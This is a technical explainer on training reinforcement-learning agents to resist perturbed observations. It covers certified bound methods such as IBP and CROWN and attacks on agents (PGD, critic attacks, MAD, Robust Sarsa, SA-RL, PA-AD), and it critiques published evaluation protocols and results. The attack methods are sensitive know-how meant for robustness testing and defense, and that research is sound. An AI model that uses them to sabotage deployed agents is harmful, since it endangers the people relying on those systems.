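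To bound an output from above, CROWN starts at the last layer and works back to the observation. It replaces each relu with its upper line if the relu's weight is positive, and with its lower line if the weight is negative. It then merges the result with the previous layer and repeats. The final bound is a linear function of the observation. The maximum of this function over B(s) is its value at *s* plus epsilon times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

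Both relu inputs in the example lie between −1 and 1, so the upper lines are 0.5 + 0.5x for relu(x) and 0.5 − 0.5x for relu(−x). Substituting them gives

g(x) ≤ −1 + 0.6(0.5 + 0.5x) + 1.5(0.5 − 0.5x) = 0.05 − 0.45x

This line reaches its highest value at *x* = −1, where it equals 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, which is the true maximum. Because *x* appears in both terms with opposite signs, the bound excludes the impossible case in which both units output 1.

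The table compares the regions for a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 1. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over that interval.

| Relaxation | Allowed output *h* | Area of the region | Bound on *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (rectangle) | 0 ≤ h ≤ 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| CROWN (two lines) | 0 ≤ h ≤ 0.5 + 0.5z | 1 | 0.5 |
| Triangle | relu(z) ≤ h ≤ 0.5 + 0.5z | 0.5 | 0.5 |

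Changing the weight from 1.5 to 0.9 lowers the true maximum to −0.1, so no observation in B(s) can change the agent's action. The linear bound is now −0.25 − 0.15x, which is at most −0.1 and so proves that the action cannot change. IBP gives a bound of −1 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 0.5, which is positive and so cannot rule out a change.

Linear bounds are not always exact. For x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, the maximum of relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂) is 2, but CROWN gives an upper bound of 3 and IBP gives 4.

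### IBP+Backward

CROWN needs the limits *l* and *u* of every unstable unit before it can draw the lines. The original version computes them by treating each hidden layer in turn as the output and working backward. For a network with L layers of *n* units, this takes about L × *n* times as long as computing the output once. A typical Atari network has 12,800 units in its first convolutional layer alone, so this is too slow for training.

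*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which avoids most of this computation by using IBP for the hidden layers and a CROWN-style backward pass only for the outputs. The backward pass takes more computation as the number of outputs grows, but a game-playing agent has few outputs, since an Atari game has at most 18 actions.

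The shortcut loses no precision for *g*, because IBP's limits are exact after one linear layer. In a deeper network, the limits are wider than necessary, which raises the upper lines. If IBP gives limits of −2 and 2 for a unit whose input actually stays between −1 and 1, the upper line becomes 1 + 0.5z, which is 0.5 too high everywhere.

In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), Xu, Shi and colleagues extended the scheme to general network structures under the name IBP+Backward and released it in a software library, auto_LiRPA. Earlier work required deriving the bounds by hand for each type of network. The library derives differentiable bounds from the network's code, so ordinary training software can minimize them. Zhang and colleagues use the library as a black box in all three of their SA-MDP algorithms.

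Training can also blend the two kinds of bound:

β × (the backward bound) + (1 − β) × (the IBP bound)

Both are upper bounds, so any weighted average of them is one too. For *g* with β = 0.5, the weighted average is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.8.

### One update of SA-DQN with bounds

The update is the same as in the PGD version, except that a bound replaces the search. For every action *a* other than the greedy action a*(s), the algorithm computes an upper bound on the margin Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*(s)) over all ŝ in B(s). The hinge penalty for the state is the largest of these bounds, or −c if they are all below −c.

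In the previous section's Pong example, the greedy action was "up", and PGD found an altered frame on which "down" led by 0.1. If the upper bound on that lead is 0.25 and the bound for staying still is −0.05, the penalty is 0.25. With κ = 0.01, it adds 0.0025 to the ordinary loss of 0.005. The true maximum lies between PGD's 0.1 and the bound of 0.25.

The algorithm bounds the difference between two Q-values directly, which is tighter than bounding each one separately. Suppose Q for "up" can lie anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, and Q for "down" anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. The separate bounds allow "down" to exceed "up" by as much as 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. But if a false frame raises or lowers both values together, "up" may always have the higher value.

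The gradient also differs because the penalty is a formula in the weights, with no altered frame to hold fixed. The gradient passes through the slopes of the relaxation lines and, where the limits come from IBP, through the absolute values of the weights.

For *g*, training against an upper bound corrects the failure of the gradient search, which could end at x = 1 and leave the dangerous weight of 1.5 unchanged. The linear bound is highest at x = −1, where it equals −1 plus the second weight, 1.5, so each update lowers that weight and leaves the 0.6 weight unchanged. The IBP bound is −1 plus both weights, so each update lowers both at the same rate.

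SA-PPO bounds how far the mean action can move from its value at *s*, and SA-DDPG does the same for the action itself. In the PPO example with mean action 0.6 relu(x) + 1.5 relu(−x) and a standard deviation of 1, the linear bound on the shift is 1.5. Its square, 2.25, equals the true maximum of the squared shift, whereas an SGLD search that moved toward positive x returned 0.36. IBP gives a bound of 2.1, whose square is 4.41. Neither method computes its bound by searching from *s*, so the zero gradient there does not matter.

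### What a lower bound on safety guarantees

The true penalty never exceeds the bound, so lowering the bound lowers the largest value the penalty can take. If training brings the bound for a state below 0, no observation in B(s) can change the agent's action there. The same calculation can later certify individual actions of a trained agent.

Zhang and colleagues overstate this when they write that minimizing the upper bound guarantees that the original objective is minimized. The weights with the lowest bound need not have the lowest true penalty, and a single update can even move the two in opposite directions. If the weights of *g* change from 0.6 and 1.5 to 0 and 1.6, the IBP bound falls from 1.1 to 0.6, but the true maximum rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The true maximum can't keep rising while the bound falls, because it can never exceed the bound.

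The guarantee also holds only for the states where training computed the bound, and only for the network's weights at that moment. Later updates can make the policy less robust at those states.

### How loose bounds over-constrain a network

With the constant in *g* fixed at −1 and a margin of *c* = 0.3, the true penalty reaches its floor when neither weight exceeds 0.7. The IBP penalty reaches its floor only when the two weights add up to at most 0.7. If they are equal, IBP forces each down to 0.35, half the limit needed for safety. In a large network, the same pressure acts on many weights and makes the output less responsive to the input, even where the agent needs to respond.

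Training against guaranteed bounds can greatly reduce an image classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues' 2019 paper reports a verified error of 66.94% for ε = 8/255. Verified error is the share of test images for which the method cannot prove that the label stays correct. This was the best result at the time, but the same network misclassified 54.02% of unaltered images.

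A tighter bound should reduce this problem, but the evidence is mixed. In one experiment in the 2019 paper, a small network learned to recognize handwritten digits while epsilon rose from 0 to 0.3. With an older method based on linear relaxation, the weights of one layer did not grow, and they began to shrink when epsilon reached about 0.2, around the time the verified error began to rise. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the error rose little. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on linear bounds over-constrains the network when epsilon is large, even though these bounds are usually tighter than IBP's.

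Which bound is tighter also depends on the network. Another digit classifier, trained with IBP at ε = 0.3, had a verified error of 10.68% when checked with IBP but 65.26% with CROWN.

One possible reason is the line CROWN uses as a lower bound on relu. If a relu's input lies between −1 and 2, CROWN uses relu(z) ≥ z, which allows the output to be as low as −1. IBP gives the correct lower bound of 0, since a relu's output is never negative. When the unit has a negative weight in the next layer, CROWN's bound is therefore looser. Training with IBP adapts the network to IBP's errors but does not penalize CROWN's.

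### Why epsilon and the IBP share change during training

At ε = 0, both bounds are exact. As ε grows, more units become unstable and the bounds loosen. For *g*, the gap between the IBP bound and the true maximum is 0.6ε, and in deeper networks the errors compound from layer to layer. If training began at the full ε, most of the penalty would come from impossible combinations, and the easiest way to reduce it would be to shrink the weights before the agent had learned anything. Raising ε slowly lets the network learn the task while the bounds are still tight.

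The schedule for β addresses the same early phase, when IBP is loosest. In the 2019 experiments, training with IBP alone did not converge reliably on every network when epsilon rose quickly and the loss had no term for unaltered images. Zhang and colleagues therefore started with only the backward bound (β = 1) and lowered β as epsilon rose, ending with only IBP (β = 0). By then the network had adapted to give reasonable IBP bounds, and the switch avoided the shrinking weights seen in linear-relaxation training.

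They made an exception for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where they kept β at 1 throughout. This gave a verified error of 46.03%, compared with 55.88% for the best earlier IBP result. Linear bounds thus did well at this small ε, although IBP was more useful at a large one.

For SA-PPO and SA-DDPG, Zhang and colleagues use a similar blend but do not give the values of β. Epsilon follows the same schedule as in the SGLD variants.

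### Cost

On a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, training for 6 million frames takes roughly:

| Algorithm | Hours | Relative to DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 15 | 1 |
| SA-DQN with PGD | 40 | 2.7 |
| SA-DQN with convex relaxation | 50 | 3.3 |

The guaranteed bound takes about 25% more time than the attack. IBP alone would require less computation, about twice as much as computing the output, but Zhang and colleagues rejected it because other researchers had found it unstable and hard to reproduce.

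They also mention that loss fusion, a technique from Xu and colleagues, could reduce training time and memory use. It treats the training loss as the network's only output, so the backward pass bounds one number instead of one margin per class. Without loss fusion, training a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with IBP+Backward took 4.7 times as long as ordinary training. Loss fusion reduced this to 2.8 times, compared with 1.9 times for IBP alone. It also reduced the memory IBP+Backward used from 4.6 times the ordinary amount to 2.3 times.

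The extra computation should matter less for PPO and DDPG, because simulation often takes up most of the training time and the PPO policy has only two hidden layers of 64 units.

### Tightness and trainability in recent work

Research on classifiers has since moved toward the looser bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent leading methods for training classifiers with guarantees. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes this to how well IBP works as a training objective. Researchers still prefer tighter bounds for checking a finished network, when the bounds no longer need to be optimized.

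The leading methods also reduce IBP's pressure by combining it with PGD. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares two of them, SABR and MTL-IBP, with plain IBP and CROWN-IBP. SABR uses PGD to find a high-loss input and then applies IBP to a small box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss at the PGD input and the IBP bound on the loss.

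Neither training loss is a true upper bound, so any guarantee has to come from a separate check after training. In the example *g*, if the PGD search moves right, SABR's small box also lies on the right and misses the danger at x = −1. An MTL-style average with equal weights gives 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.35, which is still positive, and its gradient lowers the dangerous weight at half strength.

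Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 training trials for each method on each benchmark and compared the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. With careful tuning, the older methods did much better than their published results. CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. At ε = 8/255, all four methods contributed to the best combinations, and the differences were modest. Shifting gradually from the ordinary loss to the bound, which some later work had dropped, was important for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is common in the field. The results were worse when they tuned on separate images.

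The scale of these tests has grown little. Kaulen and colleagues' largest benchmark is Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, at ε = 1/255. In 2020, Xu and colleagues had already trained on Tiny ImageNet and on a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, where the verified error was 91.27%. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) says that such training was long limited to a few network designs, although Xu and colleagues had also applied it to small transformers that classify sentence sentiment.

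None of this work trains a policy, so its implications for agents are inferred. Scale is not the obstacle for the small networks in SA-DQN and SA-PPO, though it would be for an agent with a large vision model. The decision to avoid plain IBP is worth reconsidering, since better schedules have made it competitive for classifiers and it takes less compute. SA-DQN also treats PGD and relaxation as alternatives, while the classifier results suggest averaging them. RADIAL-RL, which also trains agents with bounds, is another point of comparison.

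A badly chosen schedule may harm policies more than classifiers, because an agent's actions affect its training data. An over-constrained agent acts almost the same way in every state, so it collects little experience of other behavior. Relaxing the penalty later does not immediately supply the missing data.

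## The attacks and reporting rules used to test robustness

Researchers test whether training has made an agent robust by freezing its network, attacking its observations and recording the reward it earns. That reward is only an upper bound on its worst-case reward, so weak attacks can make an agent seem more robust than it is.

The attacks below differ in how they choose the false observation ŝ from B(s). "Plain" agents are those trained without the robustness penalty.

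### Random noise

The simplest test adds an independent random error to every coordinate of the observed state. It needs no knowledge of the agent and imitates a noisy sensor, but it is a poor measure of worst-case performance because random errors mostly cancel. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues found that this noise lowered a plain DDPG agent's reward only from 1,487 to 1,473, while their strongest attack lowered it to 142.

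### PGD on the Q-network

Zhang and colleagues attack DQN with PGD, using the agent's action on the true frame as the label, as in the FGSM attacks of 2017. The loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that action's probability. Each of K steps moves every pixel by ε/K in the direction that raises the loss. The standard test uses ten steps.

This attack is designed to change the agent's action, whether or not the change reduces reward. It can also fail to change the action when a change is possible. Suppose the attacker can produce two altered frames, and the original greedy action has a Q-value of 1.0 on both. On frame A, the other two actions have values of 1.05 and 0.2, so the agent's action changes. On frame B, they have values of 0.95 and 0.9, so it does not. The loss is 0.92 on frame A and 1.05 on frame B, so PGD selects frame B. The search in SA-DQN training would select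 frame A because it maximizes the Q-value of the best alternative action relative to that of the original action.

### The critic attack

With continuous actions, almost any false observation changes the action a little, so the attacker needs to know which changes are costly. Pattanaik and co-authors proposed in 2018 to use a critic, a network that estimates Q. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, each step moves the observation in the direction that lowers

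Q(s, π(ŝ))

This is the value of taking, in the true state *s*, the action that the agent would choose on seeing ŝ.

The 2018 attack by Pattanaik and co-authors followed the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), the value of actually being in the falsely observed state ŝ. But the agent is still in its true state *s*, so the attack should follow the gradient of Q(*s*, π(ŝ)). Pattanaik and co-authors did use this second quantity to pick the best of several random points along the original gradient, so only the search direction was wrong. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected form more successful.

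PPO causes a further problem because it learns V and not Q. The usual workaround is to show the agent the observation with the lowest V(ŝ), which repeats the mistake. For example, suppose an attacker can show a walking robot one of two false readings:

- The robot is about to stumble. V is only 2 for this reading, but the agent responds with a firm push, which is harmless in the true state and worth 9 there.
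- The robot is moving too fast. V is 8, but the agent responds by braking, which is worth only 3 in the true state.

An attacker who minimizes the value function V picks an observation that shows the robot stumbling and does little harm. In the 2020 tests, a plain PPO agent on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, earned a reward of 4,589 under this attack and 4,620 without it.

The attack also depends on the critic's quality. A critic trained alongside the policy may be inaccurate, or its gradient may point in a useless direction. The agent does not need this critic to act, so a weak critic can make the attack fail without making the agent more robust.

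An attack based on the critic can be suboptimal even when the critic is perfect, because Q measures the return with no interference after the current step. In the parking example, when the car is 2 meters from the wall, driving forward is worth 9 and staying put is worth 8.1, so the attacker keeps the car there for a return of 0. The optimal adversary lets the car drive on and crash, for a return of −9.

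### Maximal action difference

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs only the policy's weights, not a critic. For PPO, it searches B(s) with SGLD for the observation that maximizes the KL divergence from the agent's normal action distribution. The SA-PPO penalty limits this same divergence. For DDPG, the attack maximizes the squared distance between the agent's normal action and its action under the perturbed observation.

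MAD maximizes the change in the agent's action regardless of the consequences, so it selects a large harmless change over a small fatal one. On plain PPO agents, it lowered the reward on Humanoid from 5,271 to 1,140, but on Walker2d only from 4,620 to 4,469.

### Robust Sarsa

Zhang and colleagues' other new attack, Robust Sarsa (RS), fits a new critic to the frozen agent. Sarsa is an older learning algorithm that takes its name from the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The attacker runs the agent without interference, records these data and trains the critic to minimize

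[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ × max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

The first term trains the critic to predict the agent's return. It uses the action *a′* that the agent took next, whereas DQN's target uses the best next action. The second term smooths the critic by penalizing large changes in value when the action changes slightly, for example by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Convex relaxation gives an upper bound on this term. The attacker then uses the trained critic in the corrected critic attack, which also requires the policy's weights.

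The smoothness term is included because the recorded data cover only the actions the agent took, so the critic's value estimates for slightly different actions may be wrong. Suppose pushing a joint harder makes the robot fall, but the critic has a narrow false dip in value just below the usual force. The gradient leads into the dip, so the attack makes the robot push more gently instead of harder. Smoothing removes the dip and keeps the broader trend.

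Zhang and colleagues compared critics with and without this term. The table gives the rewards of plain agents:

| Agent and task | No attack | Critic without smoothing | Critic with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3,168 | 2,757 | 779 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,620 | 2,225 | 914 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 5,271 | 716 | 1,036 |
| DDPG, Ant | 1,487 | 700 | 336 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 3,302 | 1,362 | 606 |
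| DDPG, Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 |
| DDPG, Reacher | −4.4 | −24.1 | −21.7 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 1,870 | 951 | 959 |

Smoothing the critic made the attack much stronger in five of the eight cases. It made almost no difference for DDPG on Walker2d, and it made the attack slightly weaker on Reacher and clearly weaker on Humanoid.

The comparison may favor smoothing somewhat. The RS results are the lowest over several values of λ, so the smooth critic had more attempts. For PPO on Hopper, the comparison lists an epsilon of 0.05, but the paper's main results give the same RS score at 0.075. If the critic without smoothing ran at 0.05, the smaller limit explains part of the gap between 2,757 and 779. Smoothing is still a good default, but the Humanoid result is a reason to run both versions.

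### Mixing RS and MAD

The RS+MAD attack combines the two objectives. It looks for an observation that minimizes

α × Q(s, π(ŝ)) − (1 − α) × (the KL divergence from the normal action distribution)

Zhang and colleagues try several values of α and report the lowest reward. They recommend balancing Q and the divergence, and say that α is usually close to 1 because Q can be much larger than the divergence. That reasoning is backwards, since α multiplies Q. If Q varies by hundreds and the divergence by about 1, balancing them requires an α close to 0.

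The mixture was the strongest attack on plain DDPG agents in Ant, Reacher and Walker2d. In Hopper, the agent still earned a reward of 2,056 under the mixture, but only 606 under RS alone. Setting α = 1 turns the mixture into RS, so a finer search over α should have brought the reward close to 606.

### Learned adversaries

None of these attacks plans more than one step ahead. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues train an attacker that does, using the result (Lemma 1) that the adversary of a fixed agent faces an ordinary MDP. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call this attack SA-RL. One step of its training runs as follows:

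1. The attacker's network receives the true observation and outputs a change for every coordinate.
2. The algorithm clips the altered observation so that it lies in B(s).
3. The frozen agent acts on it, and the environment returns a reward *r*.
4. The attacker receives −r.

PPO then updates the attacker's network as it would any other policy. The attacker doesn't need the agent's weights or gradients, but it must run the agent for many episodes and see the true states and rewards.

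On Ant, the RS attack made a plain PPO agent stop moving, for a reward of 268, while SA-RL made it walk backward, for a reward of −872. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing SA-RL because a neural network trained by PPO may not find the best policy for the attacker's MDP. The outcome depends on settings such as the learning rate, so they train 100 to 200 adversaries against each agent and report the lowest reward.

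SA-RL is harder to use on images because it has to choose a value for every pixel. Sun and colleagues reduce this problem with an attack called PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), which has two parts. The director is a policy trained by reinforcement learning that decides how the agent's behavior should change. The actor is a gradient search for an observation in B(s) that causes this change. For a DQN agent, the director chooses one of the game's few actions, and the actor looks for an observation that makes the agent take it. For a robot with continuous actions, the actor finds the observation whose resulting action is closest to the director's target.

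With a stochastic agent, the director picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as B(s) allows. The director doesn't have to choose a distance, because the return only rises or only falls as the action probabilities in one state move along a straight line, which puts the worst point at one end. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director gives an optimal adversary. The proof assumes that the actor solves its problem exactly, which a gradient search may not do, so PA-AD can still fail where other gradient attacks fail.

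In the parking example, the director could learn to let the car drive forward at 2 meters and request "forward" again at 1 meter. The actor would then find the false reading of 2 meters that causes the crash.

Sun and colleagues compared the attacks on plain PPO agents:

| Task | No attack | Random | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
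| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD's advantage over SA-RL was largest on Ant, whose observation has 111 coordinates, compared with 11 or 17 in the other three tasks. SA-RL did more damage on HalfCheetah, despite the abstract's claim that PA-AD "universally outperforms" earlier attacks.

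The difference was greater on Atari. With an epsilon of 0.0002, about a twentieth of 1/255, PA-AD reduced a plain DQN agent's Pong score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible. SA-RL, trained for the same number of steps, only reduced it to 20. An attack that lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action reduced it to −10. SA-RL therefore did poorly because its attacker wasn't trained successfully, not because the agent was robust.

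### What access each attack needs

| Attack | Access to the agent | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | None |
| PGD | Weights of the Q-network | None |
| Critic | Weights of the policy | The critic from training |
| MAD | Weights of the policy | None |
| RS | Weights of the policy | Recorded episodes with rewards, to train a critic |
| Snooping | Recorded observations and actions | An imitation of the agent |
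| SA-RL | Permission to run it | Many episodes with rewards |
| PA-AD | Weights of the policy | Many episodes with rewards |

Snooping is an older black-box attack that Zhang and colleagues added to their tests in 2021. They train a network to imitate the agent from 100 recorded episodes, run MAD against the imitation, and feed the resulting observations to the real agent. On HalfCheetah, this reduced a plain PPO agent's score to 1,637, about as low as MAD did with full access to the agent.

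A developer who tests their own agent has its weights, so they can run every attack in the table. The access requirements matter more for judging which attacks an outsider could carry out.

### The usual protocol

Most of the scores in these papers come from the following rules:

- **Episodes:** Each score is an average over 50 episodes. Sun and colleagues use 1,000 for Atari.
- **Epsilon:** The limit is usually the same as at the end of training: 1/255 on Atari and 0.05 to 1.5 on the simulated robots.
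- **Attack reward:** The main score is the lowest average reward over all the attacks. For RS and SA-RL, this includes every critic and every adversary that the researchers trained.
- **Training runs:** Results vary a lot between runs with identical settings. For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues train 11 agents and report the one with the median reward under attack. In 2021 they train 21 PPO agents for each method.

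Reporting the lowest reward is the right principle, because robustness depends on how an agent performs in its worst case. On Inverted Pendulum, four of the five attacks left a plain DDPG agent with the full 1,000 points, but RS reduced its reward to 92. Without RS, the agent would have appeared perfectly robust.

Leaving a strong attack out of the tests can make a trained agent look more robust than it is. SA-PPO averaged a reward of 2,511 on Ant under SA-RL, the strongest attack in the 2021 tests, but PA-AD reduced the average to −1,296 with the same epsilon.

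### Small steps and fixed starting points

K steps of ε/K take a pixel to the edge of B(s) only if they all go the same way, as in the SGLD search. Suppose each step goes in the best direction with probability 0.8. After ten steps, the average pixel has moved 0.6ε in that direction, and only 11% of pixels have reached the edge. Using 50 steps of ε/50 doesn't help, because the average pixel still moves 0.6ε and almost none reach the edge. Ten steps of ε/4, with clipping to keep the pixel in B(s), would move the average pixel 0.87ε and bring 71% to the edge.

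Zhang and colleagues tested their convex-relaxation SA-DQN agents with 10-step and 50-step attacks and found that the longer attacks reduced reward no further. If the step size shrank to ε/50, the 50-step result adds little to the 10-step one. Certificates are better evidence of these agents' robustness because they don't depend on any attack.

The result of a PGD attack also depends on where it starts. PGD as described starts at the true observation, and on the one-input network *g* from the earlier sections it would never move from that point. The agent would appear safe, even though a random start exposes the weakness half the time.

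Researchers call this problem gradient masking. The network is still vulnerable, but its gradients don't lead an attacker to the weakness. Training against gradient attacks can encourage masking, because the penalty also falls when bad observations only become harder to find. Also running SA-RL guards against this, since SA-RL doesn't use the agent's gradients. But SA-RL works poorly on images, so Atari tests need random starts, larger steps and several different objectives.

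### Testing with the attack used in training

Zhang and colleagues (2020) use PGD both to train one version of SA-DQN and to test every DQN agent. The training and test objectives differ slightly, but both searches follow the gradients of the same network. The PGD-trained version may therefore have learned to resist this particular kind of search, and its score may overstate its robustness. The same concern applies to testing the SGLD version of SA-PPO with MAD, because both use SGLD to maximize the same divergence. RS and the learned adversaries are fairer tests of SA-PPO because they are designed to lower the return.

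A comparison between defenses also requires testing each one with the same attack. Zhang and colleagues test SA-DQN with ten-step PGD but compare it with the published scores of an earlier defense, based on imitation learning, that was tested with a weaker four-step version. This difference favors the earlier defense.

Even results under random noise can differ between papers. A plain PPO agent on Hopper averaged a reward of 2,915 under noise in the 2020 paper, but 2,101 in the 2021 paper. Both papers used an epsilon of 0.075, and the agent appears to be the same because its reward without an attack has the same average and spread in both. Each average under noise covers 50 episodes and has a standard error of about 100, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The two papers probably generated the noise differently.

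Testing at the training epsilon is a reasonable way to check whether the method does what it was designed to do, but it doesn't show whether the agent fails gradually or suddenly once errors exceed that epsilon. Zhang and colleagues tested PPO agents at several epsilons, and SA-PPO's lowest reward under attack stayed above plain PPO's at all of them.

### Choosing which agent and which score to report

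Training 100 to 200 adversaries against each of 21 agents would take 2,100 to 4,200 training runs for every method on every task. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues first rank the 21 agents by their lowest reward under random noise, the critic attack, MAD and RS, then run SA-RL only against the median agent. This prevents them from picking a lucky run, but the median agent under these simpler attacks may be unusually strong or weak against SA-RL.

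The choice of κ for SA-PPO in the 2021 paper is more favorable to the method. The paper reports training 21 agents for each value and keeping the value whose median agent had the highest worst-case reward under the attacks. The attacks used to test the agent therefore also helped choose it, which is like tuning a classifier on its test images. Setting one attack aside for the final test would avoid this.

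Reporting the lowest of many scores introduces an error in the other direction, making agents with erratic rewards look less robust than they are. Suppose 200 adversaries are equally strong and the reward varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 700, which is typical of some Hopper results. The lowest of the 200 averages would be about 270 below the true mean by chance alone. Running the adversary with the lowest average again on new episodes would remove this error.

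The reported minimum also doesn't always include every attack the researchers ran. The main results of the 2020 paper give 884 as the lowest reward under attack for plain PPO on Humanoid, but an attack using the critic without smoothing had reduced it to 716. This omission makes the plain agent look stronger, so it understates the benefit of SA-PPO.

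## Measured results of the two variants

The robustness penalty made agents much harder to attack in almost every 2020 test. Computing the penalty with convex relaxation produced better Atari agents, while computing it with SGLD produced better PPO agents, and the DDPG results were split between the two methods. The gain was smaller under stronger attacks published in 2021.

Unless stated otherwise, each table cell below gives the natural reward followed by the lowest average reward under attack.

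### PPO

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-PPO on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, a human-shaped robot whose observation has 376 coordinates. They compared it with plain PPO and with adversarial training, in which a critic attack altered the observations at half or all of the training steps.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
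| Adversarial training, half the steps | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| Adversarial training, all steps | 6 / 4 | −113 / −115 | 141 / 113 |
| SA-PPO (SGLD) | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| SA-PPO (convex relaxation) | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

Under the worst attack, the plain agents kept 17% to 23% of their natural reward. The SGLD agents kept 40% on Hopper, 50% on Walker2d and 92% on Humanoid. The convex relaxation agents kept 33%, 46% and 73% on the same tasks.

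On Humanoid, the penalty also raised the natural reward, by 26% with SGLD and 21% with relaxation. The plain agent's reward had a standard deviation of 1,074 between episodes, compared with 26 for the SGLD agent, so the plain agent probably fell over in some episodes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robust objective can help on tasks that are hard to learn, even without an attack.

Zhang and colleagues also trained at least 15 agents with each method. The median and both quartiles of the reward under attack were higher with the penalty than with plain PPO, so the improvement does not come from one unusually good run.

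### The collapse of adversarial training

A reward of 174 on Hopper is too low for an agent that has learned to hop. Attacks reduced the adversarially trained agents' rewards only slightly because those rewards were already low.

The collapse is not inevitable, however. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues again trained PPO agents under a critic attack, and this time the agents learned their tasks:

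| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| Adversarial training | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 5,241 / 447 | 3,469 / −672 |

Adversarial training made the agent less robust than plain PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, and more robust on the other two tasks. The total failure in 2020 therefore probably came from the training setup as well as the method. But neither paper's adversarially trained agents performed well under strong attacks.

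### DDPG

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-DDPG on five tasks. The scores are from the median agent for each method. Rewards in Reacher, a robot arm task, are negative, so a score closer to 0 is better.

| Agent | Ant | Hopper | Inverted Pendulum | Reacher | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDPG | 1,487 / 142 | 3,302 / 606 | 1,000 / 92 | −4.4 / −27.9 | 1,870 / 790 |
| Adversarial training, half the steps | – / 31 | – / 41 | – / 39 | – / −25.8 | – / 837 |
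| Adversarial training, all steps | 1,082 / −52 | 973 / 24 | 1,000 / 82 | −5.7 / −27.4 | 462 / 302 |
| SA-DDPG (SGLD) | 2,186 / 2,007 | 3,068 / 1,609 | 1,000 / 423 | −5.4 / −12.1 | 3,318 / 1,210 |
| SA-DDPG (convex relaxation) | 2,254 / 1,820 | 3,128 / 1,202 | 1,000 / 1,000 | −5.2 / −12.4 | 4,540 / 1,986 |

The dashes replace the paper's natural rewards for half-time adversarial training. Those figures are almost certainly a copying error, because they are identical to the ones for plain DDPG in all five tasks, including the standard deviations.

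Both variants beat plain DDPG under attack on every task. SGLD did better than relaxation on Hopper, and relaxation did better on Inverted Pendulum and Walker2d. With 50 test episodes per agent, the differences on Ant and Reacher are small enough to be due to chance.

The relative gap between the variants is largest on Inverted Pendulum, where the relaxation agent kept its full 1,000 points and the SGLD agent fell to 423. SGLD may have missed the worst observations during training, but a poor choice of κ could also explain the drop. On Walker2d, the relaxation agent averaged 1,986 under attack with a standard deviation of 1,993, so it probably walked well in some episodes and fell early in others.

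The penalty again raised natural reward on Ant and Walker2d. Zhang and colleagues point out that these tasks, like Humanoid, have relatively many observation coordinates. But plain DDPG had learned Ant poorly, which left much room to improve. When they added the penalty to PPO in 2021, natural reward fell from 5,687 to 4,292 on Ant and from 7,117 to 3,632 on HalfCheetah. Having many observation coordinates therefore doesn't guarantee that the penalty will raise reward when there is no attack.

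### DQN

The Atari tests covered Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner, using ten-step PGD with an epsilon of 1/255. The imitation-learning scores are from published results, which used a weaker four-step attack.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 21 / −21 | 34.0 / 0 | 1,308 / 56 | 45,534 / 0 |
| Adversarial training | 10.1 / −21 | 25.4 / 0 | 1,126 / 9 | 22,944 / 14 |
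| Imitation learning | 19.7 / 18.1 | 32.9 / 32.5 | 239 / 191 | 12,107 / 5,753 |
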